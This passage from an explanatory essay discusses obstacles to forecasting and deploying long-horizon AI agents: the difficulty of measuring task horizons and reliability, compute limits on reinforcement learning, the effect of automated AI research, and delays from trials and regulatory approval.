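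Testing gets harder for the same reason. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and attributes its width to a shortage of very long tasks. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If four people attempted each task, as on METR's test, timing them on 3,000 day-long tasks would take 96,000 hours, or about 48 years of full-time work for one person. A company that cared only whether the work was right could skip the timing, but it would still have to check the results.

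Compute could become a limit too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warned that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost in 2024–2025. Developers could easily expand reinforcement learning while it used little of the available compute. If it used 1% of training compute, a developer could increase it almost a hundredfold by moving compute from elsewhere. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. The 3.6-month doubling time measured in late 2026 suggests that the boost hadn't run out by then.

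In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from the Anthropic study. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic has apparently doubled its pace mainly by adding AI labor, so compute for experiments isn't yet the severe bottleneck that some economists expected, though it could become one later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, so finding them would require larger training runs.

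Finally, agents may be reliable enough to work unsupervised before companies have permission to use them that way. Steve Mahan rode alone in a Google car in 2015, but Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public until 2020. Engineers were still improving the cars during those five years, so not all of the delay came from proving the cars were safe and getting approval. Governments or AI companies could also slow development itself. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no such slowdown, though the group is urging an industry-wide pause.

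AI research assistants would shorten some parts of the wait more than others. Suppose developers need 40 months to make an agent reliable enough for a job, and a company then needs 12 months for trials and approval. Doubling the pace of development would cut the total from 52 months to 32, and quadrupling it would cut the total to 22. At the quadrupled pace, trials and approval would take up more than half of the wait, and faster AI research would shorten them only if regulators, insurers and customers also accepted the evidence more quickly.
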